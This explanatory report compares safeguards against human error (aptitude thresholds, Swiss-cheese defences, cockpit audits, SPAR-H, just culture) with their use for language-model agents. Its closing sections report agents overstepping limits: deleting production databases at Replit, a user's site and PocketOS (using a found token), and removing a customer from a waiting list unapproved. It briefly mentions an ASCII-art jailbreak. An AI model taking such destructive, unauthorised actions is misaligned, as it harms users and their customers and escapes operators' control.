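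A high threshold would exclude many licensed operators. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in seven of these operators scored below the population average. A minimum score of 110 would have excluded nearly half of China's reactor operators.

Operators with higher and lower scores received similar ratings at first, and no clear gap appeared until they had been in the job for about five years. Zhang and colleagues had expected the gap to widen. The ratings fit the view that abler people keep pulling ahead when a job always offers more to learn, whereas slower learners eventually catch up if the amount to learn is limited. On this evidence, a test given at recruitment would do little to improve performance in an operator's first few years.

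However, the study tested everyone only once, so the veterans and the newcomers were different people. Some weaker operators may have left before reaching ten years, and some strong ones may have been promoted. In American military data on 10,088 people in 31 occupations, by contrast, the relation between aptitude and job-specific performance hardly changed with time in service.

More than half of the variation in the Chinese ratings was between teams rather than within them. Teams with higher average ability received better ratings on all three measures, although the effect on safety participation was smaller. In the most able teams, an operator's own ability made less difference to how much they volunteered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are used to being the best lose some confidence among equally able colleagues and become less willing to help.

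The differences between teams are hard to interpret because each team's own supervisor gave the ratings. A generous supervisor would make an average team look good, and *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* lists such rater effects as part of any performance rating. Some teams may also have had better working conditions or leadership. Comparisons between members of one team largely avoid these problems, so the findings about individuals are firmer than those about teams.

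Neither set of findings shows how many errors anyone made. The supervisors judged three months of normal operation, and the study has no accident data.

### Whether any score marks a natural step

A fixed minimum would be easiest to defend if performance levelled off above some score, or fell sharply below it. *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* (Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, 2011) looked for a levelling-off in four large data sets. One covered more than 150,000 students who entered 110 American colleges in 2006, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*. Another covered more than 5,000 soldiers whose job performance the Army had evaluated. The other two compared high school test results with college grades.

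In all four, performance kept rising with scores throughout the range, and the relation was commonly stronger at the top than at the bottom. This counts against the view that everyone above a certain level is equally suitable. The weaker relation at the low end also gives no sign of a score below which performance drops sharply.

Performance could still drop sharply at some lower level of ability. Every student had won a college place and every soldier had met the Army's minimum score, so the data reveal little about people below those levels. Three of the four data sets also concern grades rather than work, but the communications trials, which did involve work, gave a similar result. Winkler and colleagues tried a model in which aptitude mattered most in the middle of the range, but it fitted no better than a straight line.

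Those trials also weaken the case for a minimum score. A team's average score predicted its success better than its lowest score did, and each additional high-scoring member raised the chance of success by about 8 percentage points. If one weak member could ruin the task, the lowest score should have been the best predictor. In these teams, able colleagues could make up for a weaker one. A minimum might make more sense for a lone engineer with access to a production database, who has no colleagues to compensate.

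A regulator can still set a cut-off for practical reasons, such as the number of vacancies or the cost of training. But it would have to choose where to set the cut-off, because the evidence does not show where it should be.

### What a threshold would achieve

The earlier example of an employer trying to keep out the worst tenth of performers used an invented validity of 0.5. Measured values can now replace it, again assuming bell curves and a straight-line relation. If the validity is *v* and an applicant scores *z* standard deviations above the average, then

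chance of being in the worst tenth = Φ((−1.28 − *vz*) / √(1 − *v*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. With a validity of 0.22, someone two standard deviations above average has a 4 per cent chance of being in the worst tenth, and someone with an average score has a 9 per cent chance. For someone two standard deviations below average, roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent, the chance is 19 per cent. Even in that group, four out of five people would not be among the worst performers.

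Averaging this chance over everyone above the cut-off gives the share of poor performers among the people admitted. Without a test, that share would be 10 per cent.

| Validity | Where the figure comes from | Top half admitted | Top tenth admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Job performance, studies since 2000 | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.31 | Job performance, 2022 estimate | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.44 | Military hands-on tests | 4.0% | 1.2% |
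| 0.51 | Job performance, 1998 estimate | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The argument about corrections affects how much an ability threshold would achieve in practice. Admitting only the top tenth would almost eliminate poor performers if the 1998 figure is right, but would cut their share by a little more than half if the most recent figure is right.

An employer has 1,000 applicants and an ability test with a validity of 0.22. If it admits the top half, about 35 of the 500 people admitted will be poor performers, meaning those whose performance would be in the worst tenth of all applicants. It will reject the other 65 poor performers, along with 435 people who would have done better. If it admits only the top tenth, four or five of the 100 people admitted will be poor performers, and about 89 per cent of the 900 people rejected would not have been. The stricter rule also needs ten applicants for every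 post, which American plants could hardly have found in 1984, when experienced operators were scarce. The average performance of those admitted is 0.18 standard deviations above the average for all applicants under the looser rule and 0.39 above it under the stricter one.

An employer can often do better with other methods. Sackett and colleagues give a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. Tests of job knowledge have a validity of 0.40, samples of the work itself 0.33, and years of experience only 0.07. A combination of six methods reached 0.61 with an ability test and 0.56 without one. The combination without an ability test still partly measures ability through its job-knowledge test, since Cucina and Hayes calculate that scores on such tests correlate with general mental ability at about 0.50.

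Ability tests are most useful before training, when recruits have no job knowledge to test. Sackett and colleagues still regard ability as the best available predictor of how well people learn when training is long and expensive. That supports the American practice of giving future plant operators an aptitude test before training and a licensing examination after it, but not using the aptitude score alone to decide who may operate the reactor.

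All these calculations concern overall performance, not error rates. A supervisor may give a low rating to someone who is slow or uncooperative but makes few errors, and the best operators may make more errors because they get the hardest work. A person can also perform well for years and then make one disastrous mistake. An employer cannot use a validity coefficient to calculate how many errors a threshold will prevent.

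The Patriot results allow a rough guess. Suppose the control room imagined earlier, which averages seven errors a week, replaced a crew from the lowest category the services accept with one from the highest. If its errors fell in the same proportion as the hits on defended assets, it would still average five a week.

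## The case for managing human error through trust, context and layered checks

If a control room hires the most able crew it can find and still averages five errors a week, it needs a way to keep those errors from doing harm. Many psychologists and sociologists who study accidents expect experts to make errors all the time. They think safety depends on how soon an organisation catches an error and how well it contains the damage.

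*Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts two responses to an accident. In the person approach, managers look for the individual who was careless or forgetful, then blame, discipline or retrain them. In the system approach, managers assume that people will err even in the best organisations, and ask how and why the defences failed. An ability threshold involves no blame, since it is applied before anyone has erred, but it rests on the same assumption as the person approach, that errors come mainly from the individual.

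Reason objects that it is "often the best people who make the worst mistakes", and that errors do not come only from an unfortunate few. For example, at Tenerife in March 1977, the captain of a KLM Boeing 747, one of the airline's most senior instructors on that aircraft, began his take-off without clearance while another 747 was on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was out of the way, and the captain assured him that it was. The planes collided, killing 583 people. One case can't show that able people make worse mistakes on average, and Reason gives no figures. But organisations tend to give their best people the most dangerous work, and junior colleagues may hesitate to correct them.

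Reason also points out that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is on duty, as when the crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island both cut back their emergency cooling. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, builds on this point in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) by telling investigators to assume that people's actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention. On that assumption, replacing the two crews would have achieved little without also changing the training and instruments.

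### Layers of defence

Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown or a second operator, has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment. Three layers that each miss one error in a hundred would together miss one in a million if their misses were unrelated.

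The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the errors and violations of the people at the controls. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and the writers of procedures have built into the system, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. They can exist for years without causing harm, and one bad decision can weaken several layers at once. An organisation can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, but the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

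The software company GitLab published a candid account of one such accident. Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair a standby database accidentally deleted the data on the production server. None of the company's several backup and replication methods was working properly. The regular backups had been failing because of a software version mismatch, and the warning emails had never arrived. GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy by hand about six hours earlier. A more careful engineer might not have typed the command, but a disk failure would sooner or later have exposed the same missing backups.

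Social scientists, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, studied organisations that rarely have accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres. According to Reason, people in these organisations expect to make errors, train to recognise and recover from them, and keep rehearsing ways things could go wrong. They follow a conventional hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency control passes to the experts on the spot until the emergency ends. Reason concludes that managers who try to eliminate all variation in human behaviour may remove a safeguard, because people keep a system safe by adjusting to events its designers did not foresee.

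The researchers chose these organisations for their good records. To show that the habits caused the records, they would also need to look for the same habits in organisations with many accidents. These organisations also selected their operators. American reactor operators must pass a licensing examination, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives air traffic control applicants an aptitude test. The research therefore shows what selected people can achieve in a well-run organisation, but it does not show how well the same methods would work with unselected people.

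### What observers saw on ordinary flights

Airlines have unusually good data on how often trained people make errors in ordinary work. In 1994 Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas began placing observers in the spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights. These audits start from the premise that crews make errors every day and that what matters is how they manage them (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003). The crews needed a guarantee that neither the airline nor the regulator would penalise them for anything the observer saw. Without it, according to *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006), they would have put on an "angel performance" and the audits would have revealed little.

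Merritt and Klinect summarise 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. The observers recorded 13,675 crew errors, about three per flight, and saw at least one error on about 80 per cent of flights. About half of the errors were procedural, such as a missed checklist item. A third were errors in handling the aircraft, such as entering a wrong altitude into the autopilot, and the rest were communication errors.

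Three quarters of these errors had no further effect. Another 6 per cent led to a second error, and 19 per cent put the aircraft into an "undesired state", such as a wrong speed or a turn towards the wrong runway. About a third of all flights entered such a state, and nearly all of them presumably landed safely. In 2025 airlines worldwide had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. If crews still make three errors per flight, they make more than two million errors for every accident, whatever its cause.

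The crews' vigilance explains only part of this record, though, because they failed to notice or respond to about 45 per cent of their errors. Only 25 per cent of errors caused further trouble, so at least one in five caused none even though the crew did nothing about it. Some were trivial, and in other cases another layer may have compensated. Klinect's list of a flight's defences includes luck. *The NOTECHS+* summarises a separate study by Thomas, in which crews overlooked almost half of the 508 errors made on 323 flights.

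The audits also give some support for choosing crews more carefully. If errors occurred at random, averaging three per flight, only about 5 per cent of flights would have none. The observers found no errors on 20 per cent of flights, so errors must cluster on particular flights. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that observers in one airline's first audit saw as many as 20 errors on a single flight.

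Some of this clustering is associated with deliberate rule-breaking. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that crews deliberately broke a procedure on 49 percent of the flights in an archive of more than 20,000, for example by doing a checklist from memory. Crews who broke no rules made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 3.9 for crews with one deliberate breach and 7.5 for crews with two or more. Flights in all these groups met about the same number of outside difficulties, such as bad weather, so the crews who broke rules did not simply have harder flights. Crews clearly differ, but the observers recorded conduct, not test scores. A stricter ability test would reduce these errors only if it also happened to select people who follow procedures.

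Managers can change conduct by other means. After its first full audit in 1996, Continental Airlines set up committees to work on the problems found and gave all its pilots a one-day course on managing errors. By the next audit in 2000, the number of approaches that did not meet the airline's criteria for a stable descent had fallen by 70 per cent, according to its safety director. There was no comparison group, so other changes during those four years may have contributed.

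### How SPAR-H weighs experience against working conditions

Cockpit audits show how often crews err under all kinds of conditions, but not how much each condition affects the error rate. Engineers who assess nuclear plants need estimates of these effects, and many use SPAR-H, a method the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. An analyst first decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including a simple decision to act, and has a base error probability of 1 in 100. Action means carrying out the decision, for instance by pressing a button, and has a base error probability of 1 in 1,000.

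The analyst then rates the conditions on eight performance shaping factors. Each rating has a multiplier, and

human error probability = base probability × product of the eight multipliers.

The table gives the extreme multipliers for diagnosis in the 2005 manual. A normal rating on any factor has a multiplier of 1.

| Factor | Worst rating | Multiplier | Best rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
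| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 | Expansive | 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | Normal | 1 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | High | 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 | Written to aid diagnosis | 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading | 50 | Good | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded | 5 | Normal | 1 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | Good | 0.8 |

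If the operator has too little time for the task or is unfit to do it, the analyst skips the multiplication and assumes failure.

Suppose that an operator has to diagnose a leak, and that every factor except experience and the display is normal. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, describe low experience as less than about six months and high experience as that of "a demonstrated master". The method then gives these chances of a wrong diagnosis:

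| Experience | Accurate display | Misleading display |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 83% |
| Normal | 1% | 50% |
| High | 0.5% | 25% |

A beginner with an accurate display is therefore less likely to fail than a master with a misleading one. For an operator with normal experience, correcting the display cuts the error probability to a fiftieth, while replacing the operator with a master only halves it. Missing procedures have the same multiplier as a misleading display, so both comparisons would also hold for them.

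The 83 per cent needs a correction, because 0.01 × 10 × 50 comes to 5, and no probability can exceed 1. When that happens, Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to use

*p* = *bm* / (*b*(*m* − 1) + 1),

where *b* is the base probability and *m* the product of the multipliers. If the master had both a misleading display and no procedures, *m* would be 1,250 and the chance of error 93 per cent. With normal experience it would be 96 per cent, so experience would make little difference in the worst conditions.

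These figures look more exact than they are. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces many of them to a 1983 handbook of human error rates and others to expert judgement. The developers inferred most of the multipliers below 1 without direct data, and kept their effects small to avoid giving too much credit to good conditions. The multiplier of 0.5 for high experience is linked to the handbook, which gives skilled workers half the error rate of novices. The multiplier of 50 for a misleading display is borrowed from an entry about controls that work the opposite way from what people expect. For missing procedures, the developers chose 10 in 1995 and later raised it to 50, although one table in the handbook suggests that people do only twice as badly without them.

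Multiplying the effects is itself largely a convention. Baweja, Coles and colleagues interviewed eight specialists for *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023) and found that few had strong views on whether to multiply the effects or add them. Studies that compared the two methods mostly favoured adding. If the effects in the leak example are added, a misleading display adds 49 to the normal value of 1 and high experience subtracts 0.5. The master's chance of error is then 49.5 per cent instead of 25, almost the same as anyone else's. Experience could therefore help much less when the display is misleading than SPAR-H implies, though the data are inconclusive.

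SPAR-H cannot show that ability is unimportant, because general mental ability is not among its eight factors. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to estimate how much time an average operator would need, since nobody can predict who will be on duty. The developers designed the method for people who had already passed a plant's selection and training. Within that group, it is reasonable to expect that a bad display, like the one at Three Mile Island, does more harm than a modest difference in skill.

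Whaley and colleagues also suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for any single human error probability. Below that, an analyst would have to include remote possibilities such as the operator having a heart attack at the controls. At that rate, a control room with 1,000 actions a day would still average three or four errors a year.

### Safety climate

The last of the eight factors, work processes, includes communication, supervision and attitudes to safety at the plant. Its multipliers are among the smallest in the method, but it may matter more over a year of accidents than in a single diagnosis. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies of what correlates with safe behaviour and with accidents. Workers' safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest links to safe behaviour. Group safety climate, a team's shared view of how much the organisation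 values safety in practice, had the strongest link to accidents and injuries.

This fits the finding from China's nuclear plants that differences between teams accounted for more than half of the variation in operators' ratings. The system approach would also predict it, since colleagues with a good climate will remind each other of a rule and speak up about an error. However, the personal characteristics in the study were mainly personality traits and attitudes, so it does not compare climate with general mental ability. Able recruits may also learn safety rules faster, so ability could have some effect through knowledge. And climate and accidents may affect each other, because a team that has just had an accident may think less of its management.

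### Trust and access to nuclear plants

In 1955, Harold Price left plant managers to decide whether an operator was "reliable and trustworthy". Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, analyse what such a judgement involves. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. People base it on their beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability here means skill in a particular area, so one may trust a colleague to repair a pump but not to negotiate a contract. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and integrity is adherence to principles that this person accepts.

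A test score is evidence only of an operator's ability. Baweja and colleagues cite work by Mount and others in which ability and conscientiousness each contributed to job performance, with no sign that one changed the effect of the other. A plant therefore has reason to look for evidence of both, because a high score on one doesn't show that an operator has the other.

American nuclear plants, for example, had to collect that evidence under an access rule that the NRC issued in 2009. A plant had to establish with "high assurance" that each person with unescorted access was trustworthy and reliable. It checked the person's identity, employment, credit history, criminal record and reputation, and had a psychologist or psychiatrist assess them. The rule applied to maintenance workers and contractors as well as operators.

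The plant also had to keep checking people after granting them access. Staff learned to watch for signs of impairment or odd behaviour in their colleagues and had to report them, along with any arrests of their own. Supervisors reviewed each person every year, and the plant repeated the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. These checks let the plant respond when a reliable employee begins to drink or falls into debt, which a single selection test before the job starts would miss.

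The NRC's fitness-for-duty rule, revised in 2008, covered a person's condition on the day. Plants had to randomly test at least half of the workforce for drugs and alcohol each year. The rule also limited operators and some other staff to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 in any seven days. These are fixed thresholds too, but they concern a temporary state. An exhausted operator can return after a rest, whereas someone who scores below the minimum on a mental ability test is unlikely to raise the score much. Whaley and colleagues count overconfidence as a form of degraded fitness, alongside fatigue and illness, and no aptitude test would screen it out.

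Observation by colleagues works only if they are willing to report what they see. At Peach Bottom the shift supervisors slept on duty along with the operators, so those who should have reported it had the same reason to keep quiet. Mayer and colleagues add that very strict controls can make it harder to learn whom to trust, because good behaviour may be only a response to the controls. The cockpit observers similarly worried that crews might give an "angel performance" because they were being watched.

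### Reporting errors without punishment

An organisation can fix only the weaknesses it knows about, and it must learn about most of them from the people who made the errors. They will not volunteer this information if they expect punishment. Reason therefore considers trust a key part of a reporting culture. He thinks this trust requires a just culture, in which everyone understands which acts are blameless and which deserve blame. He cites an estimate by David Marx, an expert on aviation maintenance, that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in that field were blameless.

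Marx later proposed that managers should console a person who made an honest error, coach one who took a risky shortcut without seeing the danger, and punish one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. In other work, Reason recommends a substitution test, which means checking whether other people with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If they might, punishing the individual will achieve little.

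American aviation has applied a version of this approach since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can send a report to a system run by NASA, which removes the names before sharing the contents. If the pilot files the report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty even if it learns of the breach by other means. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

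Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) retell the story of a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship's airborne planes diverted to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the seaman's superiors then commended him. A reprimand would have taught the rest of the crew not to report their mistakes.

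The line is hard to draw. If crews deliberately break a procedure on about half of all flights, an airline that punished every violation would have to discipline much of its workforce. Merritt and Klinect note that many of these breaches are proven shortcuts, and that a high rate can indicate too many procedures. In *Just Culture*, Dekker doubts that the line exists independently of the person drawing it. He wants organisations to ask who has the authority to decide, and he prefers to start with who has been harmed and what they need. That may help the people involved recover, but a plant still has to decide who may return to the controls.

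### The missile officers who needed perfect scores

In January 2014 the US Air Force discovered that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found test answers on an officer's phone during an unrelated drug inquiry. By the end of the month they had implicated 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crew members. Some had shared or used answers, and others had known about the cheating and not reported it.

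The pass mark was 90 per cent, and few of these officers needed to cheat to reach it. When the Air Force retested its missile crews after discovering the cheating, about 95 per cent passed. But commanders had used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers saw anything below 100 as a failure. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said after visiting the bases that the demand for perfection had created a climate of stress and fear.

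Honest officers could hardly have met that demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer answers 99 per cent of questions correctly and takes a 30-question test every month. The chance of a perfect score is 74 per cent on one test, but less than 3 per cent on all twelve in a year. If cheating is at all common, an officer with a perfect record for the year is more likely to have cheated than to have known every answer.

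The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions at the base, and the wing commander resigned. It kept the minimum standard but made the monthly tests pass or fail, so a score of 100 no longer had an advantage over 92. The case is therefore a weak argument against thresholds and a stronger one against ranking people by score, which would otherwise make sense if performance rose in a straight line with ability. It also shows how demanding perfect ability can damage integrity. Officers had learned to hide gaps in their knowledge and keep quiet about their colleagues, while a reporting culture needs people to disclose such things.

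### When the individual is the problem

A critic can reply that the system approach makes it too easy to excuse incompetence. Every error has some background of time pressure or imperfect design, so an investigator can always find a cause other than the person. A few people may also cause much of the harm. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) found that about 1 per cent of American physicians accounted for 32 per cent of paid claims over ten years. Paid claims are an imperfect measure of error, and some specialties attract more of them, but the risk of a further claim also rose with the number a physician already had.

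The cockpit audits contain similar evidence. Klinect found that about 70 per cent of unstable approaches had no clear link to an outside difficulty such as bad weather, and he attributed these to poor hand-flying. The second pilot, who serves as a check on the first, was less likely to speak up in these cases than when the trouble had an outside cause. Pilots may find it more awkward to point out a colleague's bad flying than a storm.

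Reason's account does leave room for dealing with such people. He wants managers to work on the person as well as on the team, the task, the workplace and the institution. Under his substitution test, if competent colleagues would not have made the same error, the cause probably lies with the person who did. The test does not detect poor training that all the colleagues share. It would have cleared the operators at Three Mile Island, which seems fair to them, but they would still have needed retraining before they ran another reactor.

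Some supporters of the system approach want firmer sanctions. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*, Wachter and Pronovost (2009) argue that once a hospital has provided sinks, training and reminders, it should penalise doctors who still keep neglecting to wash their hands. This is a workable order for managers, who first remove the obstacles and then hold people responsible for any remaining failures to comply.

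However, an employer can't identify a weak performer without knowing who made which errors, and confidential reporting is designed to hide that. Continental could learn from the cockpit audits that many approaches were unstable, but not which pilots to retrain. Airlines therefore also need regular proficiency checks, in which an examiner knows the pilot's name and can stop them from flying.

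## Two answers to whether human safeguards suit language models

Airlines select their pilots, test them regularly and surround them with procedures and colleagues, so no single measure has to work perfectly. A company that gives an agent access to a production database can copy much of this by testing the model first, limiting what the agent may change and having a person approve the dangerous steps. The question is practical because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

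Some people expect these safeguards to fail with language models, because organisations designed them for human errors and models make different ones. Others regard a model as another fallible worker and think the safeguards that contain people's mistakes will contain a model's too.

### Errors that are scattered and confident

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that people have designed their safeguards around familiar human weaknesses. Casinos rotate their dealers because people start to make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the patient's limb before an operation so that the surgeon cuts the right one, and they count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient.

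Such measures work because human errors follow a pattern. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also often know when a subject is beyond them, and say so. Schneier and Sanders find none of this in language models. A model's errors seem to come at random across all subjects, so it might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident either way. A manager who has seen a model explain what makes a product profitable still can't be sure that it "won't forget what money is".

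The pattern of errors affects how much a supervisor has to reread. Suppose a worker handles 1,000 requests and gets ten wrong, with eight of the errors among 100 requests on unfamiliar subjects. A supervisor who rereads only those 100 could catch eight errors. If the errors were spread evenly, those 100 requests would contain one error on average, and the supervisor would have to reread about 800 to come across eight. Supervisors can also use a worker's expressions of doubt to decide where to look.

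Schneier and Sanders support their claim with examples rather than measurements, and they were describing the models of early 2025. They also list some similarities between models and people. The wording of a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers to opinion polls. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on a person, but others would not. For example, one group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the key words as pictures made of keyboard symbols.

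They accept that some human safeguards will help, such as making a model double-check its work. They also suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which few people would tolerate. They advise confining models to decisions that suit their actual abilities. That is close to a threshold, but an employer would set it separately for each kind of task.

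### Shared flaws and unequal stakes

The technology writer Om Malik raised another difference in an April 2026 essay. A person's mistake usually stays local, but a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it in every system it works on. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each employ a database engineer, and that each engineer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding a dangerous misconception. On average one hospital is at risk, and the chance that more than five are at risk is below 1 in 1,000. If all the hospitals use the same model, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the flaw, the average is still one hospital, but either all 1,000 have the flaw or none do. If one hospital is in trouble, the region can send patients elsewhere, but it can't if every hospital fails together. However, a developer who finds the flaw may be able to correct it everywhere with one update, which would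 be much faster than retraining 1,000 engineers.

Malik also doubts that Reason's layers of defence suit models, because the layers depend on errors being made by people, whom managers can understand, retrain and hold to account. That is true of some layers, such as a just culture, but not of others, such as backups, which restore a database whatever destroyed it.

Scattered errors would be especially worrying if they were as common when the stakes were high as when they were low. People are usually more careful with actions they can't undo, so their worst errors are rarer than their trivial ones. Suppose a person and a model each make one error in 1,000 ordinary actions, but the person's rate falls to one in 100,000 when the action is irreversible and the model's does not. If irreversible actions are rare, a test of average accuracy would give the two almost the same score, yet the model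 would make 100 times as many irreversible errors. Schneier and Sanders make a more limited claim, that AI errors differ from human ones in their strangeness and not in their frequency or severity.

Carchidi (2026) applies a stricter standard in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a policy think tank. He thinks a model should enter a safety-critical system only if its performance is guaranteed. At least, its outputs must be accurate for the intended use, and the same input must always yield the same output. He cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who argues that generative AI meets neither requirement. She also objects that companies rushed it to market without a period of testing comparable to the 30 years of sustained military development that drones went through.

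But human operators offer no such guarantee either, and regulators license them anyway. Repeatability is also easier to obtain than accuracy, since Thinking Machines got identical answers from a model by accepting slower software. Carchidi's standard comes from engineering, where a buyer can demand it of a pump or an automatic shutdown system. It therefore applies more strongly when a model would replace equipment than when it would replace a person.

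### Official guidance on industrial systems

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, nine government agencies from seven countries advised in December 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CISA is the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, and operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a dam or a wastewater plant. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer that could mislead the operators.

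According to CISA and its partners, the AI used close to the machinery consists mostly of predictive models that look for signs of failing equipment in sensor readings. Companies typically use language models further away, in their business networks, where the models may analyse data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer the plant to send such data out, so that the AI system has no standing connection into the control network. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. They also say plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set level.

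The guidance is stricter than an ability threshold in one respect, because its advice against letting models make safety decisions applies even to models with high test scores. Most of its other recommendations are ordinary security practice, including access controls, audits and trials on separate equipment. The agencies tell companies to fit AI into their existing security frameworks, and they hold people responsible for physical safety whatever tools are used. Both sides can therefore cite the document. It is voluntary and has no figures comparing models' errors with those of human operators.

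The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the nine agencies, and its international partners published guidance on agents in May 2026. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes its warning that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. Unexpected behaviour in one component of an agent system can also spread through later steps. Yet the directorate's own summary recommends familiar remedies, such as strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. It also advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep them to low-risk tasks.

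Three months later the Australian Signals Directorate gave an example. An agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

### A model as one more fallible worker

People delete databases too, as the GitLab engineer did in 2017. Despite his doubts, Malik lists large failures that began with human error. In 2021, for instance, someone at Facebook ran a command without the review it should have had, and the outage took down Instagram and WhatsApp for six hours. He also cites psychological research suggesting that people expect machines to be flawless and so judge their failures more harshly. Some of the alarm about models may come from that expectation.

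Steve Jones, a database specialist, makes the practical case in Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius*. Companies already divide roles and rights among their staff so that one person's mistake can do only limited damage, and he wants the same limits for agents. He doesn't think AI is necessarily smarter or better than people, "just faster". Speed matters because an agent that made a tenth as many errors per action as an engineer, but took 100 times as many actions, would make ten times as many errors overall.

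After Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, the company chose safeguards that would work equally well for a careless employee. According to Fortune (2025), Replit automatically separated development databases from production databases and improved its system for undoing changes. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code.

Some users who lost data have blamed themselves. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the agent destroyed the live site and a database with years of course records. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the accident to a small error in setting up a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered his data with help from the hosting company.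 He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it carry out the changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have stopped it.

Blaming the user can also be convenient for a company that makes AI tools. Amazon attributed a December 2025 outage in its cloud service to "user error", although the outage followed changes that engineers had allowed Amazon's own coding agent to make, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Nolan. People may also know the right safeguards and not use them. As late as October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

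Schneier and Sanders moved some way towards this view a year after their first essay. In *AI & Humans* (2026), they argue that much of what managers know about people also works for agents. They point to Anthropic's advice to give each agent in a team a clear objective, describe the expected output, suggest tools and set boundaries, which is also what a manual on delegation would recommend. But they still say that AI systems' mistakes are sometimes "truly bizarre", and the later essay is about getting good work out of agents, which is a different problem from preventing a rare disaster.

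### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. This is a test version of the software, where mistakes should not affect customers.

The agent encountered a login credential that did not match. In an unrelated file, it found a token, a string of characters that works as a digital key, for the company's hosting provider, Railway. It used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the credential problem. The volume held the live production database. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (ABC News) that the deletion took about nine seconds. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

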